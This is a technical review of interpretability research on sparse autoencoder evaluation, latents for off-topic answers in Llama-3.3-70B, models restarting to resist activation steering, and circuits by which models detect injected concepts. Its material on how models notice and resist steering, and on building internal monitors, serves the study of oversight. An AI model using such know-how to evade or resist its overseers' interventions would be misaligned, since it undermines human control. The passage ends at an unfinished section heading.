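The second control suggests that a randomised model still gives each word a consistent starting vector, and that its random layers preserve much of that information. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "return", and a label naming that word will predict the latent's activations well. The label is correct, but it describes the input text rather than anything the model has computed.

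Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens a latent responds to. If p₁ is the first token's share of the latent's total activation, p₂ the second's, and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. In the randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise, so their latents still fired on only one or a few tokens.

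The entropy of a latent's activation across words is an easy check for an off-topic candidate. A mismatch latent should fire on many different words, because off-topic answers can use any vocabulary. If most of the activation falls on "however", the label is probably wrong. High entropy is weak evidence on its own, because it was also high in the control with random starting vectors, where the labels were nearly useless.

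Heap and colleagues' result concerns average scores, which can be high for latents that represent only individual words. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### High scores from random directions

Korznikov and colleagues examined how much the scores depend on the directions that an SAE learns. They began with artificial data, where the true features are known. Each activation has 100 entries and is the sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. Each feature has its own random direction. Some features appear in one activation out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

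All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which account for most of the variance. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK had a close match for 3 of the 3,200.

The artificial space is very crowded. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the measurement along an unrelated direction is typically off by about 0.45, compared with a strength of about 1 for an active feature. With 100 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the error would be about 0.21. Features in a real model might therefore be easier to recover, but they are also correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder.

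Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so for these models the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of partly random ones. With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learns. With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. With a frozen encoder, the encoder rows stay random, and the SAE learns only its thresholds and decoder.

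The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. The third column shows whichever partly random version did best on each measure.

| Measure | Fully trained | Best partly random version | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
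| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Interpretability here means accuracy on a detection test, where guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing uses a contrastive search to pick one latent, then measures how accurately that latent separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". The edit should change one fact, such as the country, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

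The results show that a high score on these measures does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own features. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will separate almost any two groups of texts. An accuracy of 0.69 on an off-topic search would be unimpressive if a partly random dictionary could also reach it.

However, the partly random versions are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The two versions with a restricted decoder also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent fires. Labels describe when a latent fires, so it isn't surprising that people can label these latents.

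The frozen encoder is the fairest comparison for detection, and it did clearly worse than fully trained SAEs. Across two language models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the various frozen versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

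These averages also don't show whether a particular latent deserves its name. An excellent off-topic detector could turn up in a dictionary with mediocre latents overall and be missing from one with excellent scores. A detector doesn't have to match one of the model's own features, as long as it fires on the answers it is meant to detect. The random versions show how good a result has to be to count as evidence that the SAE found something.

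### Latents with a job instead of a topic

Automatic labelling infers a latent's meaning from the texts that activate it, but some latents are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues cite a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. They therefore propose intervention scoring, which tests whether a description helps a language model recognise text written while the latent is strengthened.

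Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine latents without using any text. To find which tokens a latent makes more likely, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into next-token scores. Comparing the latent's encoder row with the token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate it.

Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, an average of 24% to 26% of latents in two Gemma-2 models were semantic, though the exact share depends on their cutoffs. The other latents may still be meaningful. For example, a latent for sarcasm may not favour any particular group of words.

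Some latents influence attention in the next layer. Attention computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information moves between them. Liu and Deng calculated how each decoder direction would change these vectors. They found some latents that would focus a token's attention on a few other tokens and some that would make a token attract attention from many others. Latents were most involved in attention in the middle layers.

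Ablation confirmed the predictions. In the median pair, removing a focusing latent changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable latent without that role. For latents that attract attention, the ratio was at least 9. The experiments covered Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the results may differ in a 70B model.

A latent with a role like this could easily be mistaken for an off-topic detector. One that directs attention back to the question might fire more strongly when the answer doesn't fit, because the next word is harder to predict. Another might make "wait" or "actually" more likely, in which case "about to correct itself" would be a better name than "off-topic". Computing the tokens a candidate promotes takes one matrix multiplication, so it is worth doing before any longer test.

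### Testing an "off-topic" label

A good test starts with a prediction that could fail, such as "this latent is more active when the answer doesn't address the prompt, whatever the subject". The tester should also write down rival labels, such as "abrupt change of subject" or "surprising text", and set the pooling method and threshold before collecting new data.

The tester runs new conversations through the model, then samples answers from each quarter of the latent's non-zero values and a larger number where the latent is zero. Raters see the whole prompt and answer but not the latent's value, and judge whether the answer addresses the prompt.

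Answers on which the latent did not fire need particular attention because some may be off-topic. The latent in the earlier example fired on 1,000 answers, 300 of them off-topic, and did not fire on 9,000. If raters find four off-topic answers in a sample of 200 from those 9,000, the best estimate for the whole group is 180. The latent would then catch 300 of 480 off-topic answers, or about 63%. Because the estimate rests on only four cases, the number missed could plausibly be anything from 50 to 450. A second sample would help narrow this range.

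**Near-miss pairs**, like shuffling, change only the prompt, but the best pairs make the answer wrong without changing the subject. In the table, the answer is always "Boil the eggs for ten minutes, until the yolks are firm, then cool them in cold water."

| Prompt | Mismatch latent | Change-of-subject latent | Egg latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I hard-boil eggs? | silent | silent | fires |
| How do I boil eggs so that the yolks stay runny? | fires | silent | fires |
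| How do I fold a fitted sheet? Actually, forget that, how do I hard-boil eggs? | silent | may fire | fires |
| How do I fold a fitted sheet? | fires | fires | fires |

The last row is like a shuffled pair, but the second row is more informative because its answer is wrong while staying on the same subject. A latent that fires only in the last two rows should be called a change-of-subject latent.

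Small changes to an input can alter which latents fire, as van der Ben and colleagues note, so the test needs many pairs. With 30 pairs like the first two rows, a latent whose value differs in every pair passes a two-sided test at the 5% level if it is higher for the wrong prompt in at least 21 of them. If 26 candidates are tested at once, the threshold should be 24 pairs, to allow for the number of tests.

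The tester can adapt the method of Tian and colleagues by asking a language model to write kinds of off-topic answers that the original search didn't include, such as answers that turn into song lyrics, respond to an earlier question in a long conversation, or are in another language. The tester needs a separate result for each kind, because absorption may affect only some of them. Even if the latent fires on all 20 answers of one kind, its true sensitivity to that kind could be as low as 86%.

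Each kind also needs on-topic examples. For instance, a latent that detects unrequested song lyrics should not fire when the user asked for a song.

**A random dictionary.** Finally, the tester repeats the whole search with random encoder rows. This doesn't require training an SAE, because detection doesn't use the decoder. For each latent in the real dictionary, the tester draws a random direction and sets a threshold at which it fires as often as that latent. The tester then puts the best random latent through the same tests as the real candidate.

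If the best of 65,536 random directions does as well as the candidate, the candidate may still be a usable detector, but its results are no evidence that the SAE found a mismatch feature in the model. The tester should repeat the random draw several times, since the best direction's score will vary between draws.

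## The 26 candidate off-topic detectors in Llama-3.3-70B

McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 latents, which they first called off-topic detectors, while trying to explain a behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B, not to build a monitor. The model sometimes restarts and improves its answer while an experimenter is still steering it off-topic, which they named endogenous steering resistance (ESR). One possible explanation is that part of the model detects the drift and triggers the restart, so they searched for latents that might detect drift, removed them, and counted the restarts that remained.

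Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, a company with an AI alignment research team. In the revised paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they claim less about the latents than in the original and add several controls.

### Steering the model off-topic

Each trial started with one of 38 how-to questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. The researchers picked a random latent unrelated to the question and added its decoder direction to the residual stream at every token of the answer. They excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answers to that question. They also excluded latents with abstract labels, because drift toward a subject such as Hawaiian travel is easier to recognise than drift toward politely refusing requests. The results therefore apply to fairly blatant distractions.

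Restarts also depend on steering strength. Weak steering barely changed the answers, and strong steering produced repetitive nonsense. Restarts that improved an answer were most common in a narrow range between the two, just below the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100.

Goodfire trained this SAE on layer 50 of the model's 80, with an L0 of 121, but McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 because it gave them better results. Hodgeson (2026) adds in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an essay on AE Studio's website, that steering at layer 50 made the answers far less coherent. A layer-50 direction can plausibly work at layer 33 because the residual stream carries additions forward to later layers. In the example about probability, the answer did turn to the subject in the latent's label.

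Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, then split each answer into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, such as "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The multi-attempt rate is the share of answers with at least two attempts. The ESR rate is the share of all answers whose last attempt scores higher than the first.

Four other language models regraded 1,000 of the answers. Any two judges agreed at least 90% of the time on whether an answer contained a restart.

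The ESR rate covers only restarts that the model puts into words, so it misses answers that return to the question without comment. The researchers tried to measure these silent recoveries with a different judging prompt, which asked for a recovery score from 0 to 10, but they dropped the measure. A person rated 40 of the same answers and gave an average of only 3.3 to those that the judge had scored 8 or more. Some of these answers had never left the topic.

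### How often the model restarted

In the probability example, the model first recommended leaning forward with closed eyes and counting the "zaps" felt in the body. According to McKenzie and colleagues' project page, it then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and explained how to count possible outcomes. The score rose from 0 to 75. The steering still affected the second attempt, which mentioned Snell's law, an irrelevant rule about how light bends.

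Llama-3.3-70B restarted this way in only 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers (about 361). The last attempt scored higher than the first in 3.8% of answers (about 185), or about half of the restarts. This counts any increase in score, however small, and some increases are probably luck. First attempts tended to be either mostly on-topic or completely derailed, so simply starting again would sometimes replace a bad answer with a good one.

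The four smaller models were Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They restarted in at most 1.2% of answers, and their ESR rates were all below 1%. McKenzie and colleagues don't attribute this to size alone, because the models also differ in architecture and training. The position of the steering could matter too, since Llama-3.3-70B had 47 layers after the steered one, compared with 24 in Gemma-2-27B and 13 in Llama-3.1-8B. If later layers do the correcting, as the researchers suspect, the largest model had the most opportunity for correction.

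Without steering, the five models together produced no restarts in 7,892 answers, so they don't restart at random on these questions. But those answers were good, scoring 90.9 on average, and left little to correct. We therefore can't tell from this control whether restarts require steering or only a bad answer.

The behaviour doesn't depend on SAE directions. When the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B with 62 directions made from the model's activations on the titles of random Wikipedia articles, the ESR rate was 3.6% (about 10 of 278 answers), with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0% to 6.5%.

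### The labels and effect sizes

McKenzie and colleagues looked for latents that might cause the restarts by running the contrastive search on matched and shuffled question-answer pairs. Their appendix lists the 26 latents they found, with each one's average activation on off-topic and on-topic text. The table shows ten of them, with some labels shortened.

| Automatic label | Off-topic average | On-topic average | Cohen's d |
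|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term definition transitions | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.85 |
| Formal acknowledgments sections | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.83 |
| Document structure and formatting tokens | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Assistant maintaining incorrect position | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.51 |
| Hesitation and uncertainty markers | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.41 |
| System header temporal context markers | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
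| Expressions of dismay or realizing mistakes | 0.002 | 0.003 | −0.06 |
| Assistant needs to correct or clarify | 0.013 | 0.018 | −0.17 |
| End of message token | 0 | 0.00002 | −0.20 |
| Response needs termination | 0.0001 | 0.012 | −0.76 |

Of the 26 latents, 18 have a positive d, meaning they are more active on off-topic text, and 8 have a negative d. The difference is statistically significant for 14 of the 18. Only three have a d above 0.8, and even that is too small to identify individual off-topic answers reliably.

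The significance test appears to be one-sided, meaning it can only detect higher activation on off-topic text. The last latent in the table has a p-value of 1.000 even though its d of −0.76 is almost as large in magnitude as the strongest positive ones. A two-sided test would probably show that several of the eight negative latents are significantly more active on on-topic text.

The labels don't fit the original name well either. The three strongest latents seem to be about definitions, acknowledgments and formatting. Labels that sound like recognizing an error, such as "Expressions of dismay or realizing mistakes", mostly belong to latents near the bottom of the list. Automatic labels are weak evidence about latents that depend on long contexts, but these labels give no indication that all 26 latents detect the same thing.

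McKenzie and colleagues dropped the name "off-topic detectors" after comments from reviewers. Their reasons were that the labels are unreliable and that the effect sizes vary too much, with many latents showing no difference or a difference in the opposite direction. They now call the group "self-correction-associated latents", but their figures and code still use the old abbreviation "OTD".

On the project page, McKenzie and colleagues still use the heading "Off-topic detector latents" and describe all 26 as latents that "fire during off-topic content". Hodgeson writes that 26 or 27 features were more active on mismatched pairs, but doesn't mention the features that were less active on them.

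### Activation before and after a restart

The researchers also tracked the 26 latents token by token through 146 answers in which Llama-3.3-70B successfully restarted. Claude marked where the off-topic part ended and the on-topic part began. The average activation across the 26 latents was 0.0119 before the restart and 0.0058 after it. It was 0.0027 in 50 answers that were correct at the first attempt. Compared with those correct answers, the latents were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part and still 2.1 times as active after the restart.

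The averages in the appendix probably come from the same 146 steered answers, although the appendix reads as if they came from the matched and shuffled pairs. The mean of its 26 off-topic averages is 0.0118, and the mean of its 26 on-topic averages is 0.0058. Both are almost identical to the values before and after a restart.

The end-of-message latent supports the same conclusion. Each shuffled pair contains a complete answer, so this latent should be about as active on shuffled pairs as on matched ones. But in an answer that restarts, the end of the message always falls in the on-topic part, which would explain why the latent's off-topic average is exactly zero. The same applies to the latent for responses that need to end. The p-values are also too small for 38 pairs. With 38 answers in each group, a d of 0.26 would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.13, but the appendix gives one below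 0.001.

If this is right, the effect sizes measure how well each latent separates the earlier, derailed part of a steered answer from the later, corrected part. Some latents may simply be more active early or late in an answer. The appendix and the activation trace would also summarize the same data, so neither would be independent evidence for the other. The latents were selected for how strongly they respond to the shuffled pairs, but the strength of that response would be unknown.

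In the trace, the latents' average activation halved after the restart even though the steering continued at the same strength. The added direction alone therefore can't explain their activation. Something about the text, or about how the model processes it, must also affect them.

The trace doesn't establish that high activation leads to a restart, because it lacks a comparison with derailed answers that never restart, which are far more common than those that do. If the 26 latents are just as active in those answers, they may mark derailed text but have little to do with whether the model corrects it. They could still be useful for detecting off-topic answers, but testing this would require comparing derailed answers with a wide range of good ones.

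The timing is also ambiguous. Activation begins to fall shortly before the model writes its restart phrase. McKenzie and colleagues consider this consistent with an internal process that comes before the visible correction. The drop could also mean that the off-topic text was already changing, for example because the model had reached the end of a list.

A separate group of "backtracking" latents behaved more like an alarm. The researchers found them by searching the labels for words such as "apologize" and "mistake". Their activation was low during the off-topic part, rose as the restart approached and peaked shortly after it began. Latents that help the model write an apology would also behave this way. Hodgeson attributes a spike during self-correction to the supposed detectors, but in the averages the backtracking latents spike instead.

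### Removing the latents

Ablation provides the best evidence that the 26 latents matter. McKenzie and colleagues repeated the steering experiment with all 26 set to zero, and compared this with zeroing each of three random sets of 26 latents. Each random set matched the originals in how often and how strongly its latents fired on normal answers.

| Condition | Answers | Multi-attempt rate | ESR rate | Average first-attempt score |
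|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% | 26.3 |
| The 26 latents removed | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 27.4 |
| Random latents removed | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% | 27.1 |

The number of answers showing ESR fell by about a quarter, from roughly 185 to 137. If every answer were an independent trial, this difference would be about 2.7 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because the answers share the same 38 questions and many share a steering latent. The fall in restarts, from about 361 to 268, is clearer, at 3.8 standard errors if independence is again assumed.

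The first-attempt scores show that ablation did not reduce restarts by making the first attempts much better. About half of the restarts led to a better answer, with or without ablation. The latents therefore seem to affect whether the model restarts, but not how well it does afterwards.

The random sets show that removing just any 26 latents of similar activity doesn't reduce restarts. But three random sets are too few to show much about how the effect varies from one set to another. The random sets were also matched on activity in normal answers, whereas the 26 latents are much more active in derailed ones. Ablation subtracts more when a latent is more active, so removing the 26 probably changed the derailed answers more than removing a random set did. Random sets matched on activity in derailed answers would be a fairer control.

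The ablation also can't separate detecting an error from writing about it, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a detector. Several of the 26 latents have labels about hesitation, uncertainty or correction. If removing them makes the model less likely to write "wait" or "I made a mistake", the judge will find fewer restarts, even if the model represents the mismatch as clearly as before. The ideal follow-up would check whether silent recoveries become more common when the latents are ablated, which requires a better measure than the one the researchers had to drop.

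In the first version of the paper, McKenzie and colleagues took the ablation as causal evidence for "dedicated self-monitoring circuits". AE Studio's March 2026 announcement, *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*, paraphrases this claim. In an ICLR 2026 abstract, McKenzie and colleagues fairly describe the latents as "causally linked to ESR". The revised paper claims only that ablating the set reduces explicit self-correction. On the project page, the researchers still write that they found "circuits that drive the behavior", a much stronger claim than a reduction of about a quarter supports.

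Hodgeson acknowledges that 73% of the effect remains unexplained. The 26 latents might contribute to more than the other 27%, because similar latents can take over when some are missing. But they could contribute only by making certain phrases more likely.

### The test on new questions

The researchers used the same 38 questions to find the latents and to test them. To check whether the results held for other questions, they repeated the steering and ablation on 20 new ones from biology, history, economics, physics and literature. They also ablated the latents with positive effect sizes separately from those with negative effect sizes. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

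| Latents removed | Answers | Restarts | Restarts that improved the answer | ESR rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 23 | 12 | 5.0% |
| The 18 with positive d | 239 | 13 | 8 | 3.3% |
| The 8 with negative d | 240 | 11 | 7 | 2.9% |
| All 26 | 238 | 14 | 9 | 3.8% |

The first row shows that ESR also occurs on other questions. The other rows support few firm conclusions because the counts are so small. Removing all 26 latents reduced the number of improved answers from 12 to 9, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of about three-quarters.

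Removing all 26 latents reduced the ESR rate by 24%, while removing the two subsets reduced it by 34% and 42%. McKenzie and colleagues describe the reductions as 30% to 45%, which is true only of the subsets.

Restarts fell more than improved answers did. The largest drop, from 23 to 11 after the eight negative latents were removed, is about 2.1 standard errors. That would be significant as a single planned comparison, but it is the largest of three. Removing each of the three sets reduced restarts, which is encouraging, but all three comparisons use the same baseline, so if 23 was an unusually high count, all three reductions will look too large.

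The researchers were surprised that removing the negative latents worked about as well as removing the positive ones. If the 26 were off-topic detectors, only removing those that fire more on off-topic text should have an effect. The researchers suggest that the negative latents might inhibit or gate other parts of a circuit. A simpler explanation is possible if the effect sizes do come from text before and after a restart. A latent that helps the model write or follow up a correction would be more active after the restart and so have a negative d, and removing it could easily make restarts less common.

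The two groups' counts of improved answers, 8 and 7, are too close to support any theory about the difference between the groups. If the true ESR rate were 5.0% and ablation lowered it by a quarter, an experiment would need roughly 4,000 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, and the test on new questions had about 240.

### Restarts without steering

A restart could be a response to the steering itself or to the off-topic text that the steering produced. To distinguish these, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of answers that had gone off-topic under steering and used them to prefill the answers of an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B. Prefilling inserts text at the start of a model's answer as if the model had already written it, and the model then continues from there.

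The unsteered model restarted after 7.0% of the 500-character prefixes and after 11.3% to 13.5% of the longer ones. In total, it restarted about 73 times in 678 continuations, and around 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When the model answered the same questions with steering and no prefilling, it restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

Reading a question followed by an irrelevant answer is therefore enough to trigger the restart, without a signal that someone has interfered with the activations. McKenzie and colleagues accept in their summary for general readers on the ICML website that the model's own off-topic text often triggers the restart. Steering seems to hinder correction, perhaps because it keeps pushing the model back toward the wrong subject.

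The two rates aren't perfectly comparable. Every prefilled answer began off-topic, while some of the steered ones may have stayed on-topic and had nothing to correct. The selection of questions also favoured long derailments and left out cases where the model restarted early, which is why the steered rate was 2% to 3% instead of the 7.4% in the main experiment. Neither problem affects the finding that restarts occur without steering.

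Models also reject prefilled text when the topic hasn't changed. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose responses were prefilled with all or part of an answer that went against their usual preference. For example, a model that normally chose a private nook was given a vote for an open-plan office. Some continuations broke off with "wait" or "hold on", some explicitly rejected the earlier answer, and some drifted back to the model's usual choice without comment. The ESR rate would miss this last group.

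*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) suggests how a model might make this comparison. In one experiment, a chat model answered a question and then reported whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. When the question left the topic open and the inserted text was about a specific subject, the model correctly reported prefilling. The experimenters then replaced the information that attention reads from the question's tokens with information from a question about that subject, which suppressed the report. When the model had written the whole answer itself, replacing this information with information that didn't match the answer made the model falsely report prefilling.

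These results suggest that the model stores an intended topic at the question's tokens and compares the answer with it. If Llama-3.3-70B does something similar, it computes a mismatch signal, and an SAE might have a latent for it. That latent may or may not be among the 26. Prefilled answers would be a good test because they contain realistic drift without steering. A useful latent should be more active on them than on good answers to the same questions, even when the model doesn't restart.

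Anyone who only needs to know whether an answer is off-topic could also give the question and answer to a second model, since the text alone is enough to trigger many restarts. Looking inside the model would be worthwhile if it took less compute or gave an earlier warning.

### Staying on topic after a restart

In ESR, the model must restart and then write a better answer while the steering continues. The answer might improve simply because language models tend to continue what they have started, so a few on-topic sentences lead to more.

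McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 answers in which the model had restarted and improved. They compared the text after the restart with two other steered answers, one with no prefix and one that began with an on-topic passage of matched length.

| Condition, all with steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| No prefix | 8.7 |
| Matched on-topic prefix | 30.4 |
| Natural text after a restart | 54.5 |

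The on-topic prefix raised the score by about 22 points, while a natural restart raised it by about 46. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. They call the rest sustained resistance and treat it as the main thing to explain.

However, selection could account for much of the difference. The 447 answers came only from successful restarts, while the continuations of the on-topic prefix included both successes and failures. In the main experiment, only about half of the restarts improved the answer. If the failed restarts averaged 8.7, the same as answers with no prefix, including them would lower the average from 54.5 to about 32, close to the 30.4 for the matched prefix. The true average for failed restarts could be higher or lower, but a fair comparison has to include them.

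The text also differs because, after a restart, the context includes the model's off-topic attempt and a statement that it was a mistake. An on-topic passage at the start of an answer includes no such rejection of the wrong subject. A stronger control would keep the off-topic attempt and the admission of error, then insert an on-topic passage that the model hadn't just written.

In this experiment, a matched on-topic passage was not enough, on average, to reproduce the quality of successful restarts. This doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for resisting steering, or that the 26 latents are part of one. In the ablation experiment, removing these latents had almost no effect on how often restarts succeeded.

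Even a good detector might not help a model resist steering. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), models fine-tuned to report steering became easier to steer on a test of factual knowledge.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

McKenzie and colleagues made restarts more common by adding a sentence to each question that told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself going off-topic. The multi-attempt rate of Llama-3.3-70B rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and its ESR rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. First attempts were about as good as before, and about half of the restarts still helped. The researchers point out that the instruction may simply make restart phrases more likely, so the increase isn't evidence that the model has a dormant monitoring circuit.

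Fine-tuning gave a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. The training data included answers written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet that contained a digression, an admission of it and then a correct answer. The training loss covered only the admission and the correct answer, so the model didn't learn to digress. After fine-tuning, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

The project page is inconsistent about whether fine-tuning improved correction success. In one place, McKenzie and colleagues write that it didn't, and in another that the model learned "how to succeed at recovery". They also report that the ESR rate of the 8B model rose from 0.4% to 18.3%. This doesn't show that the model got better at correcting itself, because the ESR rate goes up whenever the model restarts more often, even if the same proportion of restarts succeed.

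### Replications

No independent group appears to have published a replication of ESR or the 26-latent ablation. The code and Goodfire's dictionary are both public, so others could attempt one, but a convincing test would need thousands of steered answers from a 70B model. AE Studio is continuing the work with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. Hodgeson lists more models and safety-critical applications among the plans.

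The closest outside test is an informal one in the blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, which tried to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes answer a factual question incorrectly. The post asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and steered the models toward "owl". Smaller models gave the wrong answer at some steering strengths, while the larger ones became incoherent before giving it. The same pattern appeared with two further questions in the three smaller models.

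This fits the idea that larger models are harder to steer, but it doesn't test restarts. The author suspects that larger models just store facts more redundantly, so a single direction can't override those facts. A model could resist steering in this way without detecting that its answer had gone wrong.

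## Features that register a direction injected into the model

The restarts in Llama-3.3-70B don't require a signal that someone has changed the model's activations. Researchers test whether models have such a signal by changing the activations while keeping the text the same.

### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the standard experiment in 2025 and describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The experimenter computes a direction for a concept such as bread by taking the activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for the same request about other words. The experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials. The experimenter then either steers the model with the bread direction or leaves it unsteered, and asks whether it detects an injected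 thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The prompt is identical in trials with and without an injection, so any systematic difference between the answers must come from the injection. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so in those cases it hadn't inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 each reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of injected trials, with almost no false alarms.

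When a model is asked whether a concept was injected, a correct "yes" is harder to explain than a correct name for the concept. Injecting a direction for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model can name the concept without any mechanism for detecting injections. But a direction for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of having been injected.

### Carriers and gates

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Google's Gemma3-27B that produce these reports. They injected 500 concepts, one at a time, at layer 37 of 62, and another language model judged the answers. Gemma reported an injection in about 39% of injected trials and in none of the control trials. The rate on injected trials was 97% for trees and 0% for monuments.

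The researchers first replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. Doing the same to whole attention layers had little effect.

Macar and colleagues then used transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 to split the MLP outputs into latents. They measured how strongly each latent pushes the model towards "Yes" or "No" by multiplying its activation by the dot product of its decoder direction with the difference between the two words' output directions. They use the term "gates" for the 200 latents that push most strongly towards "No". Many of these normally fire just before or during negative answers. The top gate, in layer 45, is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger.

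Earlier latents, called evidence carriers, cause this fall. A carrier becomes more active as an injection along certain directions gets stronger, and its output to the residual stream lowers the gates' activations. Carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, and gates are most common in layers 45 to 61.

A toy version has one gate and two carriers. Suppose an injection moves the activation by v along some axis, where v can be positive or negative. The first carrier's value is v when v is positive and zero otherwise. The second carrier's value is −v when v is negative and zero otherwise. The gate starts at 5 and loses whatever the carriers contribute:

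gate = 5 − |v|

Let the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" be 3 minus the gate. Without an injection, the gate is 5 and the preference is −2, so the answer is "No". If v is 3 or −3, the gate drops to 2, the preference is 1 and the answer is "Yes". If v is only 1, the gate is 4 and the answer is still "No".

The gate's activation therefore peaks at zero and falls on both sides, like an upside-down V. A single latent can't produce this shape directly from the injected activation, because its encoder computes one dot product, which can only rise or only fall along a line. The gate needs the carriers as an intermediate step.

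The real circuit has hundreds of thousands of candidate carriers. Some are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others respond to interjections or informal changes of subject. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these carriers suppress many of the same gates.

Macar and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the latents' values. They use "ablating" to mean returning a latent to its value in a run without injection, not setting it to zero. Because injection lowers a gate's value, ablating the gate raises it. In the toy version, restoring the gate to 5 brings back the answer "No", while setting it to zero would produce "Yes" even without an injection.

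| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Return the gates to normal in injected runs | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Copy the gates' values from injected runs into normal ones | Detection rises to at most 25.1% |
| Return all the top gate's carriers to normal in injected runs | The gate's activation roughly doubles, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 |
| Return only the top-ranked carriers to normal | Detection falls modestly |
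| Return the 200 latents that push hardest towards "Yes" to normal | Detection barely changes |

The first two rows are good evidence that silencing the gates causes many of the reports. It isn't the whole cause, because copying the gates' values produced fewer reports than a real injection. The last two rows matter more for anyone searching a dictionary, because no small group of carriers is essential and the latents that look most like a "yes, something is wrong" signal have almost no effect.

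Naming the concept relies largely on parts of the model other than the gates. When the experimenters started the answer with a claim to have detected a thought, Gemma completed it with the right concept 57.7% of the time. When they also returned the gates to normal, it still did so 46.2% of the time.

### Why one direction is not enough

Macar and colleagues tested whether detectable concepts just point along a single "Yes" direction, which would let a monitor use one dot product. They split each concept's direction into a part along the line between the average detectable concept and the average hard-to-detect one, and a part containing everything else.

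Giving detectable concepts a hard-to-detect concept's component along the line between the averages lowered their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping the rest of the direction instead lowered it to 44.4%, so the two parts matter about equally.

Injecting opposite directions tests more directly whether the model's reports depend on a single direction. For two detectable concepts, A and B, one trial injects A − B and another injects B − A. Their dot products with any fixed direction have opposite signs, so if reports depended on one direction, at most one of the two injections could push the model towards "Yes". Gemma reported both injections in 23.3% of 1,000 such pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of hard-to-detect concepts.

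The toy gate behaves the same way, because its activation decreases for both v = 3 and v = −3. A linear classifier applied to the injected activation couldn't reproduce this, but one applied to later activations might, after the carriers and gates have processed the injection.

### The default "No" comes from post-training

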